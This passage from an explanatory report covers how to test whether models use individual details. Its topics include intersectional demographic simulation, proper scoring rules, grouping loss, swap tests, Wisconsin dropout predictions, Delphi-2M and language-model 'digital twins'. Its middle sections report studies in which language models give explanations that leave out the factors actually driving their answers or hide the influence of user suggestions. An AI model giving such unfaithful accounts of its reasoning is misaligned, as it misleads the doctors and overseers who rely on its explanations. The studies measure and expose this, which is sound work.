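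Testers can also ask the model to guess the group from the cue. Neplenbroek and colleagues report that, in Tonneau's experiment, one of the models mostly guessed "White" unless the prompt stated the user's race. If a model does not infer the group from the cue, the lack of an effect is weak evidence of how it would treat someone whose group it had identified.

### Several details at once

Most descriptions of a person contain several facts, and a model that uses each fact when given it alone may not combine them. Among all the rehabilitation patients, 40% still need care. Being older adds 20 points, and having a complication adds 15, because 55% of all patients with a complication still need care. Adding both to the 40% gives 75%, close to the true 80% for older patients with a complication. A model that used only age would estimate 60% for these patients, and one that used only the complication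 would estimate 55%.

In *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities*, Rennard and Xypolopoulos (2026) looked for this failure in eight language models. They asked each model how 1,000 Americans with one, two or three given characteristics, such as Black, Republican or over 65, would answer questions from 15 rounds of a large opinion survey. They compared about 21 million sets of simulated answers with those of real people who had the same characteristics.

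Their method infers which details a model uses from its errors. When a model simulates Black respondents, it gets their answers wrong in one way, and when it simulates Republicans, it gets them wrong in another. If it used both facts when simulating Black Republicans, its error for the pair, *e*(AB), should resemble the sum *e*(A) + *e*(B). If it used only one, *e*(AB) should resemble *e*(A) or *e*(B) alone. For GPT-4o-mini, the error for a single characteristic matched *e*(AB) better than the sum did in 78.4% of cases. For the other seven models, the share was between 75% and 81%.

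The 78.4% figure is hard to interpret on its own because the researchers use whichever of the two characteristics matches better, so a single characteristic sometimes wins by luck. To find out how often, they built artificial cases with a known answer and added random variation taken from repeated runs of the same questions. The single characteristic would win 40.3% of the time for a model that combined the two perfectly, and 84.3% of the time for a model that used only one. GPT-4o-mini is therefore (78.4 − 40.3)/(84.3 − 40.3), or 87%, of the way from perfect combination to using a single characteristic.

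A third characteristic added almost nothing. The sum of all three errors was the best match in only 8% to 10% of cases, so the models usually behaved as if they had been given only one or two facts. For real groups, simple addition came close to matching both the direction of their opinions and their distance from the national average. The models therefore failed at something a short calculation would have done well, given accurate figures for each characteristic alone.

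The models were also poor at choosing which fact to keep. They kept the one with more influence on real opinions 53% to 58% of the time, compared with 50% to 52% expected by chance. They tended to drop race and religion, which influence real opinions most. Telling the models to combine the facts or to reason step by step did not help. Two models from 2026, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, did no better than older ones on the part of the survey they were tested on.

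These results come from bare demographic labels and American opinion questions from 2017 to 2021. They do not show that a model reading a full medical file uses only two facts from it, and they do not address whether a model can imitate one particular person. But they show why one-at-a-time edits should start from the complete file. A model of this kind will respond to a complication when it is the only fact in the file, but may not when the file also contains the patient's age. To test two facts, the tester needs four versions of the file, with neither fact, each fact alone, and both. If the output with both is the same as the output with age alone, the complication had no effect once age was included, even if it changed the output on its own.

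### Comparing a model's stated reasons with its behaviour

A language model's explanation of its answer can leave out a detail that affected the answer, so reading the explanation is no substitute for running the edits. In the nursing example, the applicants' traits and skills appeared in 85% of GPT-3.5's explanations and their ages in 62%. Gender appeared in none of them, although swapping the genders reversed the model's preference.

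A model's explanation can omit details that affected its answer or cite details that didn't, so the tester can check it with the edits described above. She compares the details the model names with the details that change its answer when she edits them.

Matton and colleagues turned this comparison into a score. A second language model picked out the facts in each question and wrote edited versions, and the researchers collected 50 answers to each version. They measured a fact's actual influence by how much editing it changed the distribution of answers, and its stated influence by how often the explanations presented it as a reason. The score is the correlation between the two. On 30 questions designed to bring out social stereotypes, it was 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 0.62 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.56 for GPT-4o. On 30 questions from medical licensing exams, it was 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34 respectively.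 These scores are quite uncertain because there were so few questions, and the range for GPT-3.5 on the first set runs from 0.42 to 1.

One of the medical questions described a 19-year-old who had collapsed at cheerleading practice, refused food and insisted that she was fat. Her mental state on arrival had the most effect on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's choice of treatment, but the model never mentioned it in its explanations. It almost always cited her blood pressure and pulse, which had much less influence. A doctor who read only the explanation would check those readings instead of her mental state.

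A model can also score well and still have a serious problem. GPT-3.5 scored best on the stereotype questions, but its explanations more often concealed social bias. GPT-4o's explanations more often concealed other influences on its answers. When a question mentioned that one man was rich and the other poor, GPT-4o declined to pick which was incompetent and gave the question's ambiguity as its reason. When the researchers removed the mention of wealth, it often picked one of the men, although the question was just as ambiguous. Ambiguity was therefore at best part of the reason. A tester should check which facts the explanations leave out as well as the score.

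Newer models have the same weakness. Freedman and Toni had four families of models, including GPT-5-mini, choose between two options, such as drugs, that differed in four attributes, and name the attribute that mattered most. They then estimated, from the choices alone, how much weight each model gave each attribute. These weights predicted the models' choices on new problems 80% of the time, but the models named the most influential attribute only 61% of the time.

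In some of those mismatches, two attributes mattered about equally. The mismatch rate was 11% in the quarter of cases with the clearest leading attribute and 42% in the quarter with the least clear one. The researchers then took 314 cases in which the attribute the model named differed from the one inferred from its behaviour, and deleted each of the two attributes in turn. Deleting the inferred attribute changed the choice 59% of the time, compared with 36% for the named one. The behavioural estimate was the better guide, but the named attributes also mattered.

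The match was worse in clinical decision support, where *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) found that only 19% of the symptoms models cited drove their answers. The share was highest for anatomical findings, at 32%. In the experiment with the misleading cue, three of the four models mentioned the cue in under 2% of their explanations.

Outside suggestions need special care because they can replace the person's details altogether. Suppose a case manager writes in a patient's file that she will probably be ready to go home by day 14, and the model agrees. Its forecast is a second opinion only if it would have said the same without the note; otherwise it is repeating the case manager. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models tell users when a suggestion has influenced their answer. They asked eleven leading models factual questions with a user's suggested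 answer attached. They counted a suggestion as influential if the model gave the suggested answer when it was attached, but in at most one of four runs without it.

Nine of the models acknowledged an influential suggestion in 1% to 31% of cases. GPT-5 mini did so in 71%, but it also credited 65% of the suggestions that had made no difference, so its acknowledgement was little evidence that a suggestion had mattered. The team then trained four smaller models on their own answers, with the final statement corrected to match the result of the removal test. Afterwards, these models correctly reported whether a suggestion had mattered 85% to 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But training on user suggestions alone made the models less accurate about other sources, such as retrieved documents. A vendor who reports such training should therefore say which kinds of information it covered.

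All of these studies estimate what influenced the model's choices, then check the model's explanation against that estimate. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained the reasons into the models. They invented 100 characters, each making one kind of purchase, such as Macbeth shopping for a flat, and gave each character random weights for five attributes, such as ceiling height. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 5,000 choices that followed these weights, without showing them the weights. Then they asked the models, in separate conversations, how heavily each character weighed each attribute.

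The reported weights correlated with the weights the models actually used at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. The models could not have guessed the weights from common sense, because the weights were random, and the same models without the training gave reports that were almost unrelated to them. Further training on examples of accurate reports raised the correlations to about 0.75 and also improved the models' reports about preferences they had not been trained to have. The highest correlation that Plunkett and colleagues know of for people is about 0.80.

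The experiment shows that a model can describe what drives its choices, at least for simple trade-offs that researchers have trained into it. It does not show how the model does this. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) points out that the model might be recalling a fact it learned in training about each character's preferences, without examining how it decides. If so, its reports could be wrong when it decides in a way that the fact doesn't cover.

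A model can also choose consistently without accurately reporting how it chooses. In a follow-up, *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) trained models of different sizes on the same kind of task. All of them learned to choose according to the hidden weights, but only the largest began to report those weights accurately. In a separate run with a model of that size, its choices correlated with the target weights at 0.82 at an earlier stage of training, but its reports correlated with its own choices at only 0.25. At a later stage, the figures were 0.92 and 0.83. A tester who checked only the choices would have found the two versions similar and missed how poorly the earlier one's reports matched its choices.

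Another shortcut is to ask a model what it would have said without some detail, but this also tends to understate the detail's influence. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026) asked models that read both text and images to predict their answer if one of the two were missing, and then removed it. The typical predicted rate of change on one dataset rose from 10% to 32% when the question no longer mentioned that an unchanged answer was normal. Even so, across all the alternative wordings, the answers changed more than the models had predicted in 52 of 64 comparisons.

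Explanations still have some use. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that they help people and programs predict what a model will do in a similar case. Its example of a misleading one concerns Claude Sonnet 4.5, which predicted that a woman would earn over $50,000 and gave her occupation as the main reason. When the researchers changed her race from White to Black and her marital status from never married to divorced, with the occupation unchanged, the prediction reversed. (Because they changed both at once, the example does not show which of the two mattered. A tester would need to edit them separately.)

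A tester can use a model's explanation to choose which details to edit first. The tester should then edit the details the explanation leaves out, starting with those that would be embarrassing or unlawful to rely on, because a model's description of its own behaviour is a weak guide to what it does. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found an average correlation of only 0.04 between models' descriptions of their own behaviour and how they behaved when tested. The correlation rose to 0.19 when the models were shown a record of their past behaviour, but an outside analyst with the same record reached 0.28.

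## Testing whether the details make the judgment more accurate than a group average

Both the detailed model and the decoy respond to the patient's details, so a tester needs outcomes to tell them apart. The main difficulties are choosing a measure of forecast accuracy and a simpler forecast to use as the baseline.

### Why the tester squares the errors

Some natural ways to measure how close forecasts are to outcomes favour a forecaster who exaggerates. Suppose the tester averages the absolute gaps between forecast and outcome for the older rehabilitation patients, 60% of whom still need care. A forecaster who says 60% for everyone is off by 0.4 for the patients who need care and by 0.6 for the rest, an average of 0.48. A forecaster who says 100% for everyone, knowing this is false, is exactly right about 60% of them and off by 1 for the rest, which gives her a better average of 0.40.

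With squared gaps, the first forecaster scores 0.24 and the second 0.40, so the honest forecast gets the lower, better score. Statisticians call a scoring rule "proper" if a forecaster can't expect a better score by stating anything other than the rate she believes. Counting correct yes-or-no answers gives her no reason to state that rate exactly, because forecasts of 51% and 99% both count as "yes".

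For a tool like nH Predict, which forecasts a number of days, the right score depends on what the number is meant to represent. Fissler, Lorentzen and Mayer (2023), in *Model Comparison and Calibration Assessment*, a guide for Swiss actuaries, advise settling this before comparing models. Squared error is the right score if the number is an average stay, and absolute error, the size of the gap between the forecast and the actual stay, is right if it is a median, the stay that half of patients exceed. A few very long stays can pull the average well above the median, so a good forecast of one can look like a poor forecast of the other.

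### The parts of the squared error

The American meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that the average squared error of a set of probability forecasts splits into three parts:

squared error = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

Uncertainty is the overall rate multiplied by one minus that rate. For the rehabilitation patients it is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, whichever model makes the forecasts.

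To find the other two parts, the tester calculates the actual rate among patients who received each forecast. Calibration error is the average squared gap between the forecasts and the actual rates. Resolution is the average squared gap between the actual rates and the overall rate. Resolution lowers the total because a model that separates patients with high rates from patients with low ones makes smaller errors.

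The detailed model sorts patients into four piles with actual rates of 80%, 40%, 30% and 10%. These differ from the overall rate of 40% by 0.4, 0, 0.1 and 0.3, so the model's resolution, the average of the squared differences, is 0.065. The decoy's four piles have actual rates of 60%, 60%, 20% and 20%. Each differs from the overall rate by 0.2, so the decoy's resolution is 0.04. Its forecasts differ from the actual rates by 0.2 or 0.1, which gives a calibration error of 0.025.

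| Model | Uncertainty | Resolution | Calibration error | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.24 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Age-group | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Detailed | 0.24 | 0.065 | 0 | 0.175 |
| Decoy | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.025 | 0.225 |

The middle claim is mostly about resolution. Including the complication raises the detailed model's resolution 0.025 above the age-group model's. The decoy's resolution is the same as the age-group model's because birthdays add no predictive information.

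Recalibration removes calibration error by replacing each forecast with the actual rate among the people who received it. Recalibrating the decoy turns its 80% and 40% into 60%, and its 30% and 10% into 20%, which makes it identical to the age-group model. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) explains that recalibration uses only the score, so it can't restore information that the model lost when it turned the person's details into that score.

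Real models often give hundreds of different forecasts, with only a patient or two for each, so the tester has to pool neighbouring forecasts before she can compute rates, and her results depend on how she pools them. Gneiting and Resin (2022), in *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation*, use a procedure that pools forecasts only where the observed rates would otherwise fall as the forecasts rise, so the tester doesn't have to choose how to pool. They illustrate the three parts with two forecasts of the size of a butterfly population, one that ignores all the available predictors and one that uses them. Both are well calibrated, and the second is better only because it has much higher resolution.

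### Grouping loss

Resolution measures how much a model separates people, and grouping loss measures the separation it misses, which is the spread of true rates among people who receive the same score. For squared error, grouping loss is the average squared gap between each person's true rate and the average true rate for their score. *Beyond Calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) gives the example of a calibrated cancer model that assigns a group of people a probability of 60%. Everyone in one part of the group might have cancer, compared with 20% of the rest.

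The age-group model forecasts 60% for all older patients, but their rates are 80% or 40%, depending on whether they had a complication. Both rates differ from the forecast by 0.2, so the squared gap is 0.04. For younger patients, the gap is 0.1 and the squared gap is 0.01. The two age groups are equally large, so the grouping loss is the average of 0.04 and 0.01, which is 0.025. The detailed model gains exactly this much by using the complication.

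The "true" rates here are themselves averages. Once the centre also records who lives alone, the detailed model has a grouping loss of about 0.006, because the people it gives a 40% chance split into halves with rates of 55% and 25%. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado define every part of the error relative to a stated set of facts. An error that no model can avoid using one set of facts may be avoidable with a larger set.

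With real data, the tester doesn't know the true rates, but she can estimate a lower bound on the grouping loss. Perez-Lebel and colleagues take cases that received similar scores and split them at random into two halves. On one half, a program searches for the features that best separate positive from negative outcomes. On the other half, they measure how much the rate of positive outcomes varies between the subgroups those features define, then subtract the variation that chance alone would produce. The result is a lower bound because people within a subgroup may still differ. If 500 older patients all received 60%, the search should find the complication, and the second half should show rates near 80% and 40%.

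The researchers used this method on 15 image-recognition models. They found little or no grouping loss on familiar kinds of photograph. On paintings, toys and tattoos of the same objects, most of the models had a substantial amount, and it remained after recalibration. A model can therefore lose accuracy on an unfamiliar population without a calibration chart revealing it. *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues, 2024) found the same problem in a language model, whose confidence about people's birth dates was well calibrated overall but badly wrong for most Indian and Chinese people.

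How much grouping loss matters depends on the decision. Suppose the centre sends home everyone whose chance of needing care is below 50%. With the age-group model, it keeps all the older patients. With the detailed model, it would send home 250 of them, whose rate is 40%. With either model, it sends all the younger patients home, since their rates of 10%, 20% and 30% are all below 50%. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (2025) shows that, in general, grouping loss is most likely to cause bad decisions when the score is close to the threshold.

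Adding more details can reduce grouping loss, but it leaves fewer cases to support each rate, as with narrow reference classes. *Random Forest Calibration* (2025) points out that this raises the calibration error.

### Scoring the swap test against outcomes

The tester can now repeat the swap test using outcomes. She shuffles the personal details among patients of the same age group, runs the model on the shuffled files, and compares each forecast with what happened to the patient whose details were replaced. If the personal details carry information about the patient, the errors should be larger than before the shuffle.

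After shuffling, an older patient gets 80% or 40% depending on whether some other older patient had a complication. The detailed model now relies on an uninformative detail, as the decoy does, and its error rises from 0.175 to 0.225. The decoy's error stays at 0.225 because birthdays were already uninformative, so the change in error distinguishes the two models.

However, the rise of 0.05 overstates what the details add. Shuffling within a group leaves the spread of forecasts and the spread of outcomes unchanged and breaks only the link between them, so the error rises by twice the covariance of forecast and outcome, a measure of how far they vary together. For a calibrated model, that covariance equals the resolution gained within the groups, which is 0.025 here. The age-group baseline, at 0.20, is exactly halfway between the detailed model's scores before and after the shuffle.

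A model can pass this test without beating the baseline. Suppose a model doubles the importance of the complication, giving older patients 100% or 20% and younger ones 40% or 0%. Its squared error is 0.20, no better than the age-group model's. Shuffling raises its error to 0.30, a bigger rise than the detailed model's. The details carry information, but the model exaggerates their effect so much that they don't improve its accuracy over the baseline. A tester therefore needs to compare the model's error with both its error on the shuffled files and the baseline's error.

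She also has to shuffle the files only within each age group. If she shuffles whole files across all 1,000 patients, the age-group model's error rises from 0.20 to 0.28, even though age group is its only input.

### How many people the test needs

Even a better model makes worse forecasts for many individuals. The detailed model is closer to the outcome than the age-group model for 650 of the 1,000 patients and further away for the other 350. For example, an older patient who had a complication but went home early got 80% from the detailed model and only 60% from the age-group model. A comparison on a few dozen patients can therefore easily favor the worse model.

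To find out how many she needs, the tester computes for each patient the age-group model's squared error minus the detailed model's. The average of these differences is 0.025 and their standard deviation, a measure of how much they vary, is about 0.139. The usual formula for the number of people is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.139 / 0.025)² ≈ 240

The 1.96 limits the risk of finding a nonexistent difference to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. The calculation assumes that both models score the same patients. If the tester scored each model on a different set of patients, she would need about 980 in each set, because differences between the patients would add noise to the comparison.

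The gain in this example is large, and a gain a tenth of the size would take about 2,800 patients to detect. A vendor who reports success on 100 patients has probably been lucky or has a very strong model. The tester can ask for the standard deviation of the differences to see which is more plausible.

The more versions a tester tries, the more likely one is to look better by luck. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (Dey, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule for when to replace a confidence score. The new score must have a lower squared error on cases that weren't used to build it, and the evidence required grows in proportion to the number of candidates. The rule also treats several answers to the same question as one unit, because they tend to share mistakes. Similarly, a tester shouldn't count one patient's three admissions as three independent patients.

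### Where the comparison goes wrong

The right baseline for the middle claim is the best forecast anyone can make from the group facts alone, fitted to the same records with the same method as the model. A weaker baseline can make a model look better than it is. The seller of the age-group model could truthfully report that it cuts the squared error by a sixth compared with the overall average, from 0.24 to 0.20, even though the model uses nothing about a patient except her age group.

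A buyer also needs to compare the model with a second baseline, what people would do without it. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (2025) argues that judging a risk predictor's value requires comparing it with existing policy. For Judith Sullivan, that would have meant asking her nurses how long she would need to stay and scoring their answers alongside nH Predict's.

Leaked outcomes are harder to spot. Suppose the rehabilitation file contains a field for home equipment, which staff fill in once they have decided to discharge a patient. A model that reads this field will forecast very well in the test but be useless on the day of admission, when the field is empty. The swap test doesn't help, because the leaked detail does belong to the patient and does go with her outcome. The tester has to reconstruct each file as it stood when someone would have needed the forecast.

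Testing a model on the same patients it was trained on can produce an even larger false gain in accuracy. Suppose a developer divides the 500 older patients into 100 groups of five, using details unrelated to recovery, and forecasts each group's own rate. On those same patients, the average squared error is about 0.192, compared with 0.24 for the plain age-group forecast. On new patients, it is about 0.288. The apparent gain of 0.048 is larger than the real gain of 0.04 from knowing which older patients have the complication.

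Fissler and colleagues therefore insist on independent test data. But a random tenth of the same centre's records is only partly independent, because it comes from the same staff, years and admission policy. Testing on patients from a later year, or preferably from another centre, shows whether the gain holds where the buyer will use the model.

An average gain can also come mostly from a few people. Suppose 100 of the older patients are bedridden and all of them still need care on day 14, while half of the other 400 do. A model that recognises only these 100 gives them 100%, the other older patients 50% and every younger patient 20%. Its error is 0.18, nearly as low as the detailed model's 0.175, but four-fifths of its gain over the age-group model comes from the 100 bedridden patients, and the other 900 still get a group average.

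To detect this, the tester sorts patients by how far the model's forecast departs from the baseline and computes the gain in each part of the list. She shouldn't sort them by the gain, because it depends on the outcome, and the top of the list would include many patients for whom the forecast beat the baseline only by chance.

### Wisconsin's dropout predictions

Wisconsin ran a system from 2012 to 2023 that estimated each middle-school pupil's chance of finishing high school on time, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025). It used more than 40 facts, including test scores, attendance, race and family income. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues asked in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (2023) whether the facts about individual pupils were necessary.

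They trained two new models on about 160,000 eighth-grade pupils and tested both on another 40,000. One used only facts about the pupil's surroundings, such as the size of the year group, its average maths score and the median income in the district. The other also used the pupil's own record. The models were otherwise identical, so the first is a strong baseline of a kind that vendors seldom offer.

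Adding the individual facts lowered the squared error by 0.005, or 9.6%. The state labelled about 11% of pupils high-risk, so the researchers compared the 11% of pupils each model scored lowest. Of those the individual model picked, 61% graduated on time, compared with 68% of those the surroundings model picked. The researchers concluded that individual scores added only slightly to what was already known from pupils' schools and districts.

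They attribute this to segregation. Wisconsin's school districts differ sharply in income and race, and pupils within one school tend to have similar records and prospects. Five of the more than 500 schools accounted for a tenth of all dropouts. The researchers warn against assuming the same result in places with a different social geography, such as New York City.

Whether the gain is small depends on what it is compared with. About nine in ten pupils graduate, so forecasting the overall rate for everyone already gives a low squared error. Another model in the same study, which used all the system's own facts, had an error of 0.052 and explained about 18% of the variation in outcomes. That implies an error of roughly 0.064 when everyone gets the same forecast, so the details of each pupil may have accounted for around two-fifths of the variation the data could explain.

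The ranking improved noticeably too. The AUC, which is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen graduate higher than a randomly chosen non-graduate, rose by 0.082, from about 0.80 to 0.89. The lead researcher, Juan Perdomo, told The Markup (2023) that data on whole schools or districts would give "equally reliable predictions", which is a stronger claim than these figures support.

The argument is stronger on what schools would do with the scores. Each model lists 4,400 of the 40,000 test pupils as high-risk. About 1,700 of the pupils on the individual model's list won't graduate on time, compared with about 1,400 on the surroundings model's list. Perdomo and colleagues assume that help raises any listed pupil's chance of graduating by the same amount. If that amount is five percentage points, helping the pupils on either list produces 220 extra graduates.

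But if one in eight of the pupils who would otherwise fail instead graduated because of the help, the individual list would produce about 215 extra graduates and the other list about 175. We can't tell from the state's data which assumption is better. The researchers estimated that a high-risk label led to a rise of about five points, with a range from a two-point fall to a 12-point rise.

The surroundings model also gives every pupil in a district nearly the same score, so it misses struggling pupils in good districts, a weakness that an average hides. Its high-risk list left out a tenth of the test pupils, although the individual model put their chance of graduating below 90%.

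### Disease histories

Individual details helped much more clearly in *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* (2025), where Shmatko, Jung and colleagues forecast more than 1,000 diseases. Their model, Delphi-2M, uses the technology behind chatbots, but instead of words it reads a person's past diagnoses in order, with the age at each. It also takes in sex, body mass, smoking and drinking. They trained it on 402,799 volunteers in UK Biobank, a large British health study, and kept back 100,639 others. The baseline was the rate of each disease among people of the same age and sex.

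The researchers gave the model the histories of more than 63,000 people up to the age of 60 and had it simulate what came next. In the first year, 17% of the diagnoses it predicted were correct, compared with 12% to 13% for forecasts from age and sex alone. The advantage shrank with time, and after 20 years fewer than 14% of the model's predictions were correct. The researchers also ran a swap test, in which they shuffled the earlier histories between participants. The simulated futures then matched the real ones less well. Since every history stopped at 60, age could not explain the difference.

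The model also ranked people better than chance within groups of the same age and sex. Its average AUC was 0.76, where 0.5 would mean that personal history added nothing. Some of this advantage came from diagnoses that doctors were already close to making, since one illness often leads to several recorded diagnoses within weeks. When the researchers left ten years between the forecast and the diagnosis, the AUC fell to 0.70, so most of the advantage did not depend on these imminent diagnoses.

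The team chose the model's settings using the same 100,639 people they tested it on, which could make those results slightly too good. They therefore also tested the model on later UK records and, without changing it, on 1.93 million people in Denmark. The Danish test is more demanding because most people in the later UK records were also in the training data.

The gain varied greatly between diseases. Delphi-2M's forecasts for asthma and arthrosis stayed close to the average for the person's age and sex, so the history added little, while its forecasts for septicaemia and death differed widely from person to person. For diabetes, the result depends on the baseline, because Delphi-2M's forecasts were less accurate than those from HbA1c, a single blood marker that doctors already use to diagnose it.

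## Checking language models that claim to answer as a particular person

Delphi-2M forecasts only diagnoses. Some companies now sell a much broader product called a "digital twin", a language model that receives data about one person and then answers new questions as that person. Market researchers want to use twins in place of survey panels, and some health researchers hope twins will help them choose advice for individual patients. Twins usually meet the weak claim, since different data produce different answers. The middle claim is easier to test here than for a tool like nH Predict, because the tester can put the same question to the person and to her twin.

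### The Columbia test

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, tested a language model's imitations of 1,784 Americans. Each person had already spent about two and a half hours answering more than 500 questions about their background, personality, reasoning and economic preferences. The researchers gave these answers to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to make a twin of each person. They then invited the same people back for 19 new studies and asked the twins the same new questions. The studies had 164 outcomes, such as how willing someone was to share a certain article or apply for a certain job. The researchers registered the outcomes and main measures in advance, so they couldn't pick the favorable ones afterwards.

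The accuracy score is one minus the average gap between the person's answer and the twin's, divided by the length of the scale. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and her twin answers 6, the gap is a sixth of the scale and the accuracy is 0.83. A second measure is the correlation, for each outcome, between people's answers and their twins' answers.

| What the model received | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
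|---|---|---|
| All of the person's answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| (Random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |

A vendor could advertise these twins as 75% accurate, but GPT-4.1 scores 73% without any information about the person. Giving it the full data about the person adds 1.4 percentage points, and 14 facts such as age, income and political party account for 1.2 of them. The remaining 0.2 points could easily be due to chance.

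The accuracy score doesn't capture all of the difference because it averages absolute gaps, which favors answers in the middle of the scale. If people's answers were spread evenly across the scale, a program that always gave the midpoint would score 0.75.

Personal data make more difference to the correlation. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation between people that the twins' answers account for, which is about 4% for the full twins and 2% for the demographic ones. (Without personal data, one would expect a correlation of zero. It is 0.080 because some people saw different versions of a question, and the model's answers changed with the version.)

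Personal data can improve correlation without improving accuracy. Peng and colleagues imagine two people with similar demographics who rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4 out of 7. Demographic twins might answer 3 for both, while full twins might answer 3 and 5. Every answer is off by one point, but only the full twins put the two people in the right order. In terms of squared error, the full twins gain resolution, but an equal calibration error cancels the gain because their answers are one point too high.

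A small sample of human answers would be enough to correct such an error. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma (2026) tried this with twins that filled in personality questionnaires. The correction removed most of the difference between the twins' and people's average scores but, as expected of a recalibration, barely changed the correlations across people.

Peng and colleagues also tried other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and a version of GPT-4.1 that they trained further on the survey data. The original GPT-4.1 with its randomness switched off did best, with a correlation of 0.232. The twins did little better as a substitute for a survey. The researchers estimated that the average answer of all the twins was about as close to the true average as the average of ten real people's answers would be.

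### Correlating across questions or across people

Joon Sung Park and co-authors had reported much better results in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), using twins built from two-hour interviews with more than 1,000 Americans. On a long-running American social survey, the twins reproduced people's answers 85% as accurately as the people themselves did two weeks later. Peng and colleagues note that Simile, a start-up based on this work, has raised $100 million.

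Park's team also reported a much higher correlation than the Columbia team, but they calculated it differently. Park's team correlated each person's answers with her twin's across all the questions, while the Columbia team took one question at a time and correlated people's answers with their twins' across all the people.

In an invented example, three rehabilitation patients rate four statements from 1 (disagree) to 7 (agree). A program with no information about any of them answers for each patient with the group's average.

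| Statement | Anna | Ben | Carla | Program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I want to go home soon | 7 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| The food is good | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| I sleep well here | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| The staff listen to me | 5 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

Anna's column and the program's column rise and fall together, because all three patients want to go home and none of them likes the food. The correlation between the two columns is 0.95, and it is the same for Ben and Carla. The program's accuracy by the Columbia formula is 0.89. But in any row, the program gives the same answer for all three patients, so its answers can't be higher for a patient whose own answer is higher. The correlation within a row is therefore undefined, and researchers usually count it as zero.

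A tester who wants to correlate answers across questions can first subtract each question's average from everyone's answers. Anna's answers become +1, −1, +1 and 0, while the program's answers all become 0. The remaining differences set Anna apart from the other patients, and a twin of Anna has to predict them.

Real language models can also score well with almost no information about the person. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment by Stereotyping*, asked seven models 55 questions from the World Values Survey, which covers subjects such as family, religion and trust in institutions. When the models were told nothing about the person, their answers had average correlations of 0.34 to 0.60 with a real person's answers across questions. Adding the person's demographic profile raised GPT-5.1's correlation only from 0.58 to 0.61. If a vendor reports a correlation of 0.6 across questions,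 its model may therefore be using almost no information about the person.

Zhang and Ma computed both correlations for twins of people from the survey the Columbia team used. The correlations across questions were medium to large. Most of the correlations across people were below 0.30, and in about half of the tasks they were no higher than random answers would produce.

Park's twins did use their interviews. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) cites figures from a later version of that study, in which twins built from interviews reproduced people's answers 83% as accurately as the people themselves did, compared with 74% for twins built from demographics alone. The interviews added a useful nine points, but demographics alone were enough for most of the score. Peng and colleagues add that nobody outside Park's team can check how far the interviews overlapped with the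 test questions, because the data are not public.

### The pull toward the group's typical answer

Zhong and colleagues also tested whether the models gave people the typical answers of their demographic group. The profiles listed six facts, such as age, education and occupation. For each group, they took the median answer to each question as typical. For each of 1,000 people, they then checked whether the model's 55 answers were closer to the typical ones than the person's own answers were. If another member of the group had answered in the person's place, this would happen about half the time. With profiles, it happened for 28% to 83% of people, depending on the model, and the figure was above 50% for six of the seven models.

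A model could also get a high share by giving bland answers that are close to the middle of every group. To check for this, the researchers ran a permutation test, shuffling the group labels 10,000 times, so that a young person might count as old, and recalculating the share each time. If bland answers were the whole explanation, the real labels would give about the same share as the shuffled ones. For five models, the real labels gave a higher share than at least 95% of the shuffles for all six facts, so those models' answers for each person were shifted toward that person's own group.

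Zhong and colleagues call this stereotyping, but a profile of six group facts gives a model little else to work with. The age-group model in the rehabilitation example always forecasts the group average. No patient's own outcome of 0 or 1 can match that average, so the model's share would be 100%, even though age alone allows no better forecast. A high share therefore doesn't prove that the forecasts are bad, but it is a problem for anyone who wants the answers to stand in for real people, who vary much more.

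The evidence from Columbia is more damaging because each twin had hundreds of the person's own answers to draw on. The twins' answers still varied less than people's did for 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, their answers differed by 13% of the scale from those of twins given only demographic information, and by 25% from the real people's. Part of the 25% comes from people answering inconsistently, which no twin could remove.

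Zhong and colleagues then replaced the profile with a short conversation in which the user mentions the same facts while asking a chatbot for career or investment advice. The pull toward the group weakened in all seven models. The average share fell from 66% to 44%, and GPT-5.1's fell from 81% to 32%.

The answers mostly didn't move closer to the person's own, even though this looks like personalization. With four of the seven models, they matched the person's answers less well than when the model had no information at all. The conversations may explain this, because GPT-5 wrote the user's side from the profile and invented any individual detail it added. In a further test with 80 conversations between chatbots and real people, three of the four models tested also moved away from the group's typical answers. But that test measured only the distance from the group, so it can't show whether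 the answers were closer to the person's.

Giving a model demographic facts about a person can make it worse at imitating that person's group. In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) had 23 models rate texts for politeness, intimacy and offensiveness, with and without a profile of the rater. They compared each model's ratings with the full spread of ratings from real people in the rater's group. For models trained to follow instructions, the profiles seemed to make little difference on average, because they moved the ratings closer to those of majority groups and further from those of minority groups.

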